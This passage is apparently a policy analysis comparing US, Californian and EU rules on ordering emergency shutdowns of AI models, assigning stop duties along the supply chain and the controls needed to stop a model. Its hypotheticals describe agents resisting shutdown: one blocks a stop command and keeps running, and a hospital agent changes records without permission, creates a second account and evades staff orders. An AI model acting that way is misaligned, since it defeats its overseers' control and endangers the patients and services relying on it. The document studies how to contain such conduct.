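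The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, such as an agent interfering with a shutdown command. To do so, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies. The Secretary can then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one customer's account to shutting down the model.

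A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it, and the bill does not expressly require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first.

The bill does not give the company a hearing on the order or a right to written reasons. The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. By comparison, a medical device company can get a prompt hearing, and the FDA must cancel an order that proves unfounded.

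The proportionality rule does not mention the harm that a shutdown might cause. The Secretary has to consider the risk to critical infrastructure only when writing general rules on how companies must be able to restrict their models. Those rules could provide for moving customers to a backup system. A hospital's protection from a shutdown's effects would thus depend largely on rules that officials had written before the emergency.

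Homeland Security might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill has no faster deadline for urgent cases.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House. Section 8 of the House text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and internal use as well as public release, so it could apply to a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

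The word "imminent" may exclude very little. The bill defines it as "present or impending", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could therefore argue that it only has to show that the risk exists now, even if the harm may be years away.

A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly. In the phenformin case, the judge asked whether serious harm was likely before ordinary proceedings could finish, but section 8 sets no such test.

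The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The Secretary must normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and promptly give the company a chance to fix the problem afterwards. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

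To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them to the model and attach the results. The order expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding based on current facts. Similarly, US courts can halt the sale of a suspect consumer product for up to 30 days at a time.

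The company has 10 days from a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard that section 8 does not define. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department would judge its own order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if the company requests a hearing and the Secretary has not decided by the time the provisional order expires, Commerce cannot issue a final order. It also cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Delay would therefore help the company, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would help the government.

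Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those criteria or the imminent risk has ended, and must answer a company's application to lift it within 14 days. Anthropic had no published criteria to meet in June.

An order can also be narrow. It could suspend agents that have access to power-grid controls but leave a bank's help desk running, or apply only until a particular safeguard is in place.

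Under the bill, courts may not review a provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. If the company then sues, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., must set a schedule within 10 days, but it can overturn the order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The restrictions on the Claude models lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order of that length could begin and end before the Secretary had to decide anything at a hearing. If no final order followed, the company could not challenge the provisional order in court on ordinary grounds. Consumer product law gives companies more protection, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission must sue before issuing an emergency order without a hearing.

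Under both bills, only the company can ask the department to reconsider. Hospitals and businesses that rely on the model have no formal way to tell officials how a shutdown would affect them.

### One incident under each bill

Suppose a company sells access to a model that runs agents for electricity companies. On 1 March 2027, its testers find that the model can take control of power-grid equipment without human help, and the company tells the government. On 8 March, an agent working for a customer blocks a command to stop and keeps running for an hour. Nobody is hurt, and the company reports the incident the same day. The table shows what could happen under each bill if it were the only one in force.

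| Date in 2027 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Homeland Security cannot issue an order, because nothing has happened outside a test | Commerce begins to assess the risk |
| 2 March | The agents keep running | Commerce suspends the agents with a provisional order, without prior notice |
| 8 March | The blocked command is a covered incident | The agent is already offline, so the incident does not happen |
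| 9 March | Homeland Security orders the company to suspend the agents | The suspension continues |
| 11 March | The company petitions the Secretary at the 48-hour deadline | The company is preparing its case |
| 12 March | The company awaits an answer | The company requests a hearing on the last possible day |
| 16 March | The Secretary has not answered, so the petition fails | The company awaits a hearing |
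| 11 April | The suspension continues | The Secretary rules against the company on the last possible day |
| 14 April | The suspension continues | Commerce issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would lapse |
| 8 May | Last day to go to the D.C. Circuit | The company can already challenge the final order in court |
| 13 July | The order remains in force unless Homeland Security or a court has ended it | The final order expires unless Commerce has made a new finding |

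In this example, the agents stop a week earlier under the FRONTIER Act than under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the company has to wait 43 days after the first order before it can bring an ordinary court challenge, while under the AI Kill Switch Act it could have gone to the D.C. Circuit on 9 March.

The result changes if the tests find nothing alarming and the blocked command is the first sign of trouble. Homeland Security could still act under the AI Kill Switch Act, because interference with a shutdown command is enough, but that Act does not cover a dangerous model that has not yet done anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It probably could not do so for an agent that had been booking meeting rooms, so the FRONTIER Act may not cover a model that ignores commands but has not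 yet come close to a catastrophe.

The example also assumes that the company reports promptly. If it took the full 15 days that the AI Kill Switch Act allows, Homeland Security might not hear about the blocked command until 23 March.

### Fines and prison sentences

A company that disobeyed an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Breaches of the bill's other duties, such as reporting incidents, would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Before imposing either penalty, Homeland Security would have to offer a hearing and consider whether the company had acted in good faith.

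The maximum penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, the lowest amount at which the bill applies. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue. The Attorney General could also sue, which might be more effective against a very rich company, because a judge can order it to comply.

An exception in the AI Kill Switch Act could defeat the Act's purpose. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown and the stop mechanism failed, the model could run for 29 more days while engineers repaired the mechanism. The company could then argue that it owed nothing, although daily penalties for that period could have reached $580 million. The exception makes sense for a report delayed by a software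 fault, but Congress could exclude shutdown orders from it.

The FRONTIER Act sets a lower civil maximum of $10 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. An executive who secretly kept a suspended model running would have much more to fear from these criminal penalties than from a fine the company could pay. The criminal penalties would not apply to an engineer who tried to stop the model and failed, because the violation would not be wilful.

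In an enforcement case, the Attorney General could get a court order without showing that the violation would cause irreparable harm, which governments and companies normally must show. The company could argue that a final order was invalid only in a separate lawsuit, and it would have to obey the order during that lawsuit.

### Whether a company must stop without an order

Neither bill plainly requires a developer to stop a model on its own initiative. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and maintain the ability to shut a model down, but it would not require them to use it when an incident occurs. In the example, the company could have left the agents running on the night of 8 March without breaching any express duty in the bill.

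Homeland Security might be able to fill this gap through its rules on companies' shutdown abilities. In those rules, it could try to require companies to use the bill's graduated measures as soon as they see evidence of a credible risk. But a company could object that the bill only authorises rules about what it must be *able* to do, and that only an order can make it act.

The FRONTIER Act is less direct. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Unlike SB 53, the federal bill would have officials set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so the Commerce Department could perhaps require developers to commit to suspending any model that blocks a stop command.

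Recall law is stricter on this point, because US carmakers with a known safety defect and EU manufacturers of dangerous consumer products must act without waiting for an order. An emergency government power would work better if AI developers had a similar duty.

### Replacing other federal powers

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they did so under another law, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a new power without limiting existing ones.

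The exclusivity clause might not have prevented the June order. It applies only when officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could have argued that the real reason was fear of a cyber weapon, citing David Sacks's public statements. Because the government's letter did not explain its motives, a court would then have had to infer them.

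If Lutnick had used section 8 instead, he would have needed facts pointing to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The few minor vulnerabilities Anthropic described would have fallen far short. Anthropic's evidence that other AI models could find the same flaws might have helped it less, because the bill excludes risk from already public information only if people can find that information somewhere other than in another general-purpose AI model.

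### California's proposals

California considered a shutdown requirement two years before these bills. An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training certain large models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The bill's September 2024 text would also have prohibited developers from using such a model, or offering it to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

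That prohibition went further than either House bill. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would apparently have had to stop offering the model without waiting for an order. But the prohibition did not cover use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not apply to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and opponents objected to its "technically infeasible requirements", according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported.

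The feasibility objection looks weaker for hosted models now that Anthropic has taken two of them offline within hours, but it remains strong for open-weight models.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Four outside experts advised on the work, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

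The state released its recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident.
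- Companies would develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Combining verified protocols with an emergency power is sensible. If someone has already checked that a company can stop its model, officials are less likely to discover during an emergency that the company cannot carry out their order.

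The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session of the legislature or using powers the state already has.

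An order from California could affect users outside the state. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, the company could legally have kept running driverless cars elsewhere. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. If the state ordered one of them to stop running a model, rather than just to stop serving Californians, users in other countries would lose it too. The company would probably argue in court that one state cannot regulate a service for the whole world.

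Congress might also limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause applies only to federal officials, but another section deals with state laws on safety disclosures, audits and independent verification. A federal law could therefore affect the testing that California wants to combine with its shutdown power.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

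An auditor might discover that a company's stop command does not work. But because the commitments are voluntary, they give officials no new power to make the company repair the command or switch off the model in the meantime.

### Who should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. In a September poll they cite, half of US adults thought AI development should pause, so politicians may feel pressure to create a shutdown power before answering those questions.

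Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a similar concern about undefined triggers and untested shutdown procedures in the California and federal proposals. However, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, praised California's plan for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America. That guidance would still need to become precise legal wording before a company could tell when the state might act.

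A developer should have a duty to stop a runaway model, but it should not be the only one with the power to decide. Its staff know the model best and can act within minutes, but the company has revenue at stake and, like OpenAI in July, may not realise what is happening.

Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an "off-switch" means having the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict AI if governments ever decide to, not shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca. Governments have good reason to build this capacity early, since officials cannot write a law, hire experts and test a procedure in the middle of an emergency. But Bourgon was mainly concerned with agreements to stop advancing the most powerful AI, which would need much wider powers than an order to shut down one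 model.

If the government holds the power, it matters which department exercises it. Homeland Security already deals with cyberattacks and essential services. Commerce has more experience testing AI models, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it also promotes American business and issued the disputed June order. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in Commerce, whom the Secretary would have to consult but could overrule.

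Cabinet secretaries serve at the pleasure of the President, so either department could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had angered the White House. The power could also threaten free speech, because many people use chatbots to read and write about politics. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring written reasons for orders and making them expire automatically, but 45 days without ordinary court review is long enough to seriously damage a company.

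A judge could provide a quicker check. The government could order an immediate stop but would then have to persuade a court within a few days that the evidence justified it. US judges regularly handle urgent requests, and consumer product law already combines an emergency order with a lawsuit. The main difficulty is expertise, since a judge might have to assess thousands of pages of agent logs over a weekend. An independent technical adviser could help, and the judge would only need to decide whether the stop should continue, not what caused the failure.

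The largest companies have reason to prefer one national system, which would spare them conflicting orders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. It also supports government intervention to keep safety in step with AI capabilities, with concrete proposals to follow. But if only the federal government could order a shutdown and it refused, nobody else could order one. Congress could let states issue short-term emergency orders that lapse unless a federal court extends them.

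Some critics oppose a mandatory switch no matter who controls it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of their servers. In that situation, a legal order to the developer would achieve little unless someone could cut off the servers from outside.

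A shutdown can also cause harm. If air traffic controllers came to depend on an AI model, an order to switch it off could be as dangerous as a fault in the model. This risk is a good reason to allow partial restrictions and to require essential services to have a fallback. It is a weaker reason to reject a shutdown power altogether, because a model that airports depend on so heavily could also do enormous damage if nobody could stop it.

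## Who must act: developer, host, deployer and API user

A shutdown order works only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. Ideally, the law would place the duty on whoever can both see the problem and stop it. Waymo can do both with its robotaxis. But with an AI agent, one company may train the model, another run the servers, a third build the agent and a fourth give it access to confidential files.

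### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to the model and its answers, across all customers | The model, one capability or one customer's access |
| Cloud host | Computing load, network traffic and who pays the bill | The servers and their connections |
| Company building on the API | The agent's instructions, tools and record of actions | The agent, for one customer or all of them |
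| Deploying organisation | Effects on its own files, and complaints from staff | The agent's passwords and access to its systems |
| End user running an agent | What the agent does on their screen and in their accounts | That session, and the permissions they gave it |

The developer has the most power to stop an agent but may not see the problem clearly. Suppose an agent cancels 40 hospital appointments. The developer's records show a model issuing 40 commands, and would look much the same if a doctor had asked for the cancellations. The hospital knows that nobody asked for them, but it can only lock the agent out of the hospital's systems.

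It can also be unclear who is responsible within a single company, as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company would still have to decide which of these people may switch a model off at night without asking anyone.

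### When a customer becomes a provider in the EU

Under the AI Act, the main duty to correct or disable a high-risk system falls on its provider. A start-up that builds an agent and sells it under its own name is the agent's provider, even if another company trained the model inside. Someone else can take over the role later. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

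- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital could do the last of these without writing code, by using a general office assistant to rank emergency patients. It would then have a provider's duties for the system, even though it cannot change the underlying model.

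The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put this prohibition in its terms, and a hospital that ignored it would have all the provider's duties but no right to help under this rule. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so it will apply from the same dates as the duties to disable or suspend high-risk systems.

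A different test determines who is the provider of a modified general-purpose *model*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. A start-up that fine-tuned the model with 6 × 10²³ operations, 0.2% of the original amount, would be far below it. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to the Commission's guidelines.

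The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. They also recommend a database of models and their modifications. After a loss of control, this would give a regulator a first list of copies to look for, though people who wanted to hide a copy would not register it.

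The rules for high-risk systems also need more detail. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

### Whom the US bills cover

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a "covered entity". In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company must meet three conditions:

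- It operates the AI technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The technology must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

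These conditions mainly describe the largest developers. A cloud company could also qualify if it sold access to a developer's model and earned $500 million a year from it, but one that only rented out servers could argue that it did not operate the model. The bill would not cover a start-up with $20 million in revenue, even if the start-up's own agent had escaped control. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, so it might be able to include smaller companies later, but it would have to consider the cost to small businesses.

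The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Any frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and obey emergency orders, whatever its revenue.

Stricter rules would apply to larger developers. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This organisation would have access to the developer's records. If it concluded that inadequate safeguards had left a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, it would itself have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

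An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and their successors. A company could not avoid it by moving the model to a subsidiary or selling the business. The order would also bind anyone else who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with those companies in the suspended activity. That could include a cloud host that kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order.

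Unless Commerce decided otherwise, the order would also cover any model made by modifying the original's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. It would also cover derived models, which are those developed after the order and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations. This would stop a developer from training a replacement on the old model's answers and releasing it under a new name. A replacement finished before the order would fall outside the rule on derived models, but Commerce could name it in the order if it posed the same risk.

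An order under the bill could cover models held by people it does not bind. For example, it could cover a stranger's fine-tuned copy, but it would bind the stranger only if they knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer or another company bound by it. Someone who downloaded the weights a year earlier and had no contact with the developer could plausibly say they were acting alone.

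### A model bill that treats AI as a product

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a bill for US states to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026). The bill would classify the most capable models as products even when companies deliver them as a service. Their developers would count as manufacturers, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

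A developer could avoid liability as the manufacturer by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, nor would any change that the developer should have known releasing the model would enable. A company that published a model's weights would therefore struggle to blame a user who removed the safeguards.

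Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and attributes 70% of the harm to the developer, 20% to a start-up and 10% to a hospital. The patient could collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which would then have to recover $900,000 from the developer and the start-up.

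The model bill contains no direct duty to switch off an AI model. A court deciding whether the AI model was defective would consider whether people could realistically have intervened in time and whether the companies had a process for withdrawing it. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to build a working stop mechanism, but a lawsuit comes only after someone has been harmed.

### An agent in a hospital

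Suppose a start-up builds an agent on a developer's hosted model and sells it to a hospital group with sites in Germany and Ohio. The agent ranks emergency patients by urgency and has permission to read their records but not to change them. On Monday 2 October 2028, staff find that it has been changing records and has created a second user account. They tell it to stop, but it continues through the second account until the hospital's IT department blocks both accounts. Nobody is hurt, and the hospital phones the start-up the same day.

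The AI Act should be in full effect by then, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). For simplicity, the agent in this example first went on sale in 2028 and is not a medical device, which would be subject to other reporting rules.

In Germany, the hospital group is the deployer and must monitor the agent. It must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the start-up and the national authority. According to the European Commission, if it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the start-up immediately and then the authority. If it cannot reach the start-up, the rules for providers on reporting serious incidents apply to the hospital group.

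As the agent's provider, the start-up must investigate the risk and inform the authority. The failed stop command probably breaches the Act, so the start-up must also correct or disable the agent for every hospital that uses it. Changing patients' records without permission may infringe EU privacy rules that protect fundamental rights. If so, it is a serious incident that the start-up must report by 17 October. If a patient had died because of a changed record, the deadline would be 12 October.

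The developer must report serious incidents involving its model without undue delay, but it may not know about this one. The Act does not expressly require the start-up to tell the developer. Brown argued in 2023 that companies using AI need ways to pass problems up the supply chain to whichever supplier can best fix them. In this example, whether the start-up does so depends on its contract or goodwill.

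In Ohio, neither federal bill would require the hospital or the start-up to report anything. If the start-up nevertheless emailed the developer on 4 October, the developer would have until 19 October to report the incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security could order the developer to suspend only the start-up's account, so other customers would keep their service. The developer would have to notify users of the order "to the extent practicable", but it might not know which hospitals used the agent. Only the start-up could warn all the hospitals, and the bill would not require it to.

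Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report within 72 hours, by 7 October, if the email gave it reason to believe that it had lost control of its model. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The hospital could send Commerce its own confidential report, because the bill would open the reporting channel to the public. But a fault in one hospital group might not amount to the catastrophic risk that Commerce would need to show before suspending the model.

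| Task | EU law | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The hospital monitors the agent, and the start-up monitors its product after sale | No express duty | A large developer follows its own published framework |
| Report | The hospital without undue delay; the start-up within 15 days of a serious incident | The developer within 15 days of becoming aware | The developer within 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
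| Stop | The hospital suspends use; the start-up corrects or disables the agent | The developer, if Homeland Security orders it | The developer, if Commerce orders it |
| Notify users | The start-up tells the hospitals | The developer tells users about an order where practicable | No express duty |

EU law works better in this example because it places duties on the parties closest to the agent, while the bills focus on the developer, which is the last to find out. However, the developer would be much better placed than the hospital to notice the same fault in many companies' agents.

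### The same agent on an open-weight model

Instead of using a hosted model, the start-up could download an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fine-tune it with 6 × 10²³ operations and run it on rented servers. The developer could then no longer stop the agent by closing an account.

Under EU law, the hospital and the start-up have the same duties as before, and the start-up can carry out its own because it runs the copy. Releasing the agent under an open-source licence would not free the start-up from these duties, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Because the start-up used only 0.2% of the original computing power, it does not become the provider of the model. The developer remains the provider and must still report serious incidents, as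 the duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open models. But the developer can do little about the start-up's copy except publish a warning and offer a repaired version.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, perhaps nobody would have a duty to act. The start-up does not earn enough to qualify as a covered entity. The developer may earn little from a model it gives away, and a court might not accept that a download page is similar to an API or a hosted service. If the developer also sold a hosted version, it might be a covered entity, but obeying an order would stop only that version.

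Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, has focused on models that developers keep on their own servers. In August 2026, he said Congress should pass the bill that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Those models are an urgent problem and the easiest to switch off. But companies could also run open-weight models as agents, which the bill largely leaves to later rules.

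The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for both the original training and later fine-tuning. On one reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model because its version took slightly more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. It would then have 72 hours to report and a duty to obey any emergency order. On another reading, only the start-up's own 6 × 10²³ operations count, which is far below the threshold. The first reading would place the duty on someone who can stop the agent, but it would also treat a student who fine-tuned the same model over a weekend as a frontier developer.

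| Party | Can it stop the start-up's copy? | EU law | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No | Must report serious incidents and mitigate systemic risks | Covered only if it meets the sales and revenue conditions | Must report incidents it learns of and obey orders |
| Start-up | Yes | Must correct or disable the agent | Not covered | Depends on how courts count computing power |
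| Cloud host | Yes, by cutting off the servers | No express duty | Probably not covered | Bound only if it knows of an order and acts in concert with a company the order binds |
| Hospital group | Only in its own systems | Must suspend use | Not covered | No express duty |

The cloud host is the most important omission. If the start-up went bankrupt or did not respond, the host might be the only company able to stop the agent. Lawmakers could require hosts to cut off identified servers when an authority orders it, without requiring them to monitor what every customer runs. This requirement would not help with a copy on someone's home computer. A private user is not a deployer under the AI Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act exempts personal use, so the only person able to stop that copy would have no duty to do so under either law.

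### What contracts can add

Developers' standard API terms generally let them suspend a customer who breaks the rules, threatens the security of the service or puts the developer in breach of the law. Under such a clause, the developer can suspend the start-up without waiting for a court. But the clause does not require the developer to stop the service, and the hospital usually has no contract with the developer and so no contractual basis for asking it to do so.

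The AI Kill Switch Act would make part of this contractual practice a technical requirement. Covered companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they or Homeland Security identified as risking a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the terms of service.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This applies even to suppliers that release general-purpose models under an open-source licence, though they would probably struggle to sign an agreement with every start-up that downloads their weights. The AI Office may also publish voluntary template terms, which smaller companies could use instead of negotiating alone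 with a large developer.

Those terms should cover emergencies. In the hospital example, the contracts could require the start-up to tell the developer within an hour if a stop command fails. They could also require the developer to pause the start-up's agents on request, and the start-up to forward any shutdown notice to its hospitals immediately. Both companies would need a contact who answers at night. The hospital would need a fallback, such as nurses ranking patients themselves, and enough warning to switch to it unless the danger required an immediate stop.

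Contracts can also shift costs onto the wrong party. The Future of Life Institute states that developers routinely pass liability to customers who can do little to test the model or make it safe. Its model bill would void any clause requiring others in the supply chain to cover a developer's liability under the bill. Voiding these clauses seems fair where the model itself is defective. A start-up that gave its agent access to records the agent did not need would still be liable for its own part in the harm.

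### Whether the developer should carry the main duty

Several good reasons support putting the main duty on the developer. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Developers are also few, so a regulator can know in advance whom to call. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring large developers to register three contacts. Brown pointed out that smaller companies further down the chain may lack the power or skill to fix a problem. And if a model's fault appears in a thousand products, the developer can act faster than the start-ups that make them.

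The strength of this argument depends on what has gone wrong. If the agent in the hospital changed records because the start-up had mistakenly given it permission to edit them, withdrawing the model from every other customer would be disproportionate. A developer liable for such mistakes might also refuse to serve hospitals, or insist on reading patients' data to protect itself.

Hacker and Holweg prefer to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer. They describe a model's output as the joint result of the developer's work and the customer's changes. They argue that duties should grow with the extent of the changes and the likely harm. The developer would test the original model under standard conditions, and the customer would test the modified version in the setting where it will operate. If the original performs well and the modified version does not, they consider it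 reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer.

That comparison helps decide who should pay, but it is less reliable after a loss of control. A standard test may miss a fault that appears only when the model has a hospital's tools and several hours to work. Comparing the two versions also takes time, and nobody should leave the agent running in the meantime.

If several companies share the duty, each may wait for another to act, or dispute that the duty applies to it, as Amazon did over the recall of other sellers' goods. Even an hour's delay could be too long with a runaway agent. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by making the duty to stop independent of blame. Each party that learned of a loss of control would immediately stop whatever part of the system it could, then tell the companies directly above and below it in the chain. Courts could divide the costs later. EU consumer law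 already works in a similar way for importers.

Under such a rule, the hospital would block the agent's accounts, the start-up would disable the agent everywhere, and the developer would check whether other customers had the same problem. If the start-up did not respond, the developer would also have a duty to cut it off. For an open-weight model, that duty would have to fall to the cloud host.

Under this rule, a customer's false alarm could force a company to shut down a useful service. The first stop should therefore be as narrow as the evidence allows, and the law should protect companies that pause a service in good faith. A start-up that cannot afford staff to watch its agents around the clock could pay another company to do so, or sell an agent that stops automatically when nobody is watching. If it can do neither, it should not sell agents that rank emergency patients.

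## The technical means to stop a model and prove it has stopped

Whoever has the duty to stop an AI model needs working controls. The developer of a hosted model can usually limit it in several ways before switching it off for everyone. The developer also needs evidence that nothing is still running, because staff who wrongly believe the model is off will stop watching it.

### From blocking one user to shutting down everywhere

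*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how a developer could respond to a danger that it discovers only after releasing a model. The paper adapts methods that security teams use against computer intrusions. The responses include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses and shutting the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, since introduced in Congress, uses the phrase "deployment corrections" in the title of its main section.

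The table lists the main measures from mildest to most severe. A developer can combine them or go straight to the last one.

| Measure | Example | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a user | Block an account that is running a hacking agent | A reliable link between each request and a customer |
| Slow the service | Limit each customer to 20 requests an hour | A limit that staff can change at once |
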